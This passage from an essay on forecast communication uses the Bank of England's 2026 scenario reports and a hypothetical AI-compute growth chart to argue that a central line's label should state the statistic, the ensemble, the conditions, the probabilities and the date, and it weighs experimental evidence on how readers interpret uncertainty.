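The letters A, B and C are about as neutral as labels can be, but others soon replaced them with descriptions. Reuters (2026) accurately called Scenario A "least inflationary". investingLive (2026) called the three scenarios "mild", "moderate" and "severe", and described B as "the moderate case", which could easily lead a reader to infer that B was the Bank's main forecast. The brokerage Pepperstone's *April 2026 BoE Review* (2026) criticised the scenarios as too far apart "to provide any signal at all".

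Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, defended both the central forecast and the fan chart that summer. In *Central reservations*, he argues that if a central bank does not give its own central view, markets and commentators will supply one. He also cites a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former member, that when there is an odd number of scenarios, people may wrongly take the middle one as central. Taylor suggests being more flexible about the number of scenarios and giving some guidance on their probabilities. Goodhart's warning is plausible, but an even number would not stop people from averaging the middle two.

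The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) brought back the central projection three months later, alongside scenarios. The Bank's experience shows that leaving out a central case has a drawback, even when forecasters have good reason to be unsure. It doesn't show which format the public understands best, because the economy changed at the same time as the charts.

### What a label should state

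A useful label for a central line would give five pieces of information.

- The statistic tells readers what kind of middle they are looking at. "Half of the runs end higher" is clearer than "median" for people who do not remember the definition.
- The ensemble tells them what the statistic summarizes, such as 1,000 runs of one model or the answers of 13 employees.
- The conditions tell them what the forecaster held fixed. The Bank made unusually large errors after the pandemic, and Taylor attributes much of the peak error to energy prices and other global factors that departed from the assumed path. A reader who knew about the assumption could have judged the forecast more fairly.
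- The chance of a higher or lower outcome tells them how far to rely on the line. It is especially important when the line is not a median.
- The date tells them which evidence the forecaster had. According to TNOnline's *BoE eleva projeções de inflação e crescimento do Reino Unido*, the Bank's November 2026 report raised its inflation forecast for the end of 2027 from 2.1% to 4.0%. Anyone still using the previous forecast would have thought that inflation would soon be back near its target.

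### Relabelling a compute chart

Suppose that in October 2026 a forecaster publishes a chart with one thick line, labelled "business as usual". The line shows the compute of the largest training run, which the forecaster assumes will grow fourfold every year, from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 to about 1.3 × 10²⁹ in 2030 (5 × 10²⁶ × 4⁴).

The forecaster also ran a model 1,000 times with different values for spending, chip performance and the length of training. The 2030 value is above the line in 300 runs and below it in the other 700, with a median of 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. For every run, the forecaster assumed that governments set no new limits on training and that no war cuts off the supply of chips.

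Readers can misread the label "business as usual" in several ways. An electricity planner might mistake the line for the expected outcome and prepare for a training run more than twice as large as the median. An investor might think the line requires no change in spending, when developers would have to spend much more every year. A regulator might think this line differs from the others because it assumes no new rules, although the same assumption applies to all of them.

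A more informative label still fits in one sentence: "If the largest training run keeps growing fourfold a year, it will use 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, but 700 of our 1,000 model runs from October 2026 end lower and 300 higher, all assuming no new limits on training and no war that cuts off chips."

A planner who needs an unconditional forecast should also get the overall chance of exceeding the line. If there is a 20% chance that one of the assumptions fails and keeps the largest run below the line, and a 30% chance of exceeding the line otherwise, the overall chance is 0.8 × 30% = 24%.

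### How well the evidence supports each element

Stating the numerical chance of a higher or lower outcome has the best experimental support. A study of bus arrivals tested a message much like the new label. The message gave an arrival time of nine minutes and a "very good chance", about 85%, that the bus would come in seven minutes or later. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, people who saw this message or other information about uncertainty made better decisions about when to be at the stop than people who saw only an arrival time. At some probability levels, the message worked as well as the best graphs.

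Readers can still misunderstand numbers if they don't know what they refer to. When German respondents read a forecast with a 30% chance of rain, most thought it would rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. The compute label should therefore specify that 300 runs "end higher", because readers could misinterpret "30%" on its own. Numbers may also have little effect on behaviour when the probability is low. In two experiments with tornado warnings, maps with probabilities made people more likely to protect themselves where the chance of a tornado was above 50% or 60%, but made little difference at lower probabilities. A power company might likewise ignore a 30% chance of higher demand even if it understood the label.

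The experiments also support explaining the line in words right next to it. People did badly with keys and tables of definitions, and much better with text they could not avoid reading. But putting a one-sentence label beside a line differs from replacing the chart with text, and nobody in these experiments had to read anything as long as the compute label.

The case for naming the statistic, the ensemble, the conditions and the date rests on judgement. Past misreadings show what can go wrong when labels omit these details, but the experiments did not test whether including them prevents the errors. A longer label might make readers less likely to notice the probability. If the label is too long, the conditions and the ensemble could go into the caption, but the statistic and the probability should stay beside the line.

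Long labels can disappear when other people copy a chart. A newspaper with one column of space will not print 50 words beside a line, and someone posting a screenshot may crop the caption. The forecaster could write a short version inside the chart, such as "Fourfold growth continues (30% chance of more), Oct 2026", which a screenshot would keep unless someone deliberately removed it. Anyone who redraws the chart can still choose new words, but a short label would give them less reason to go back to "business as usual".
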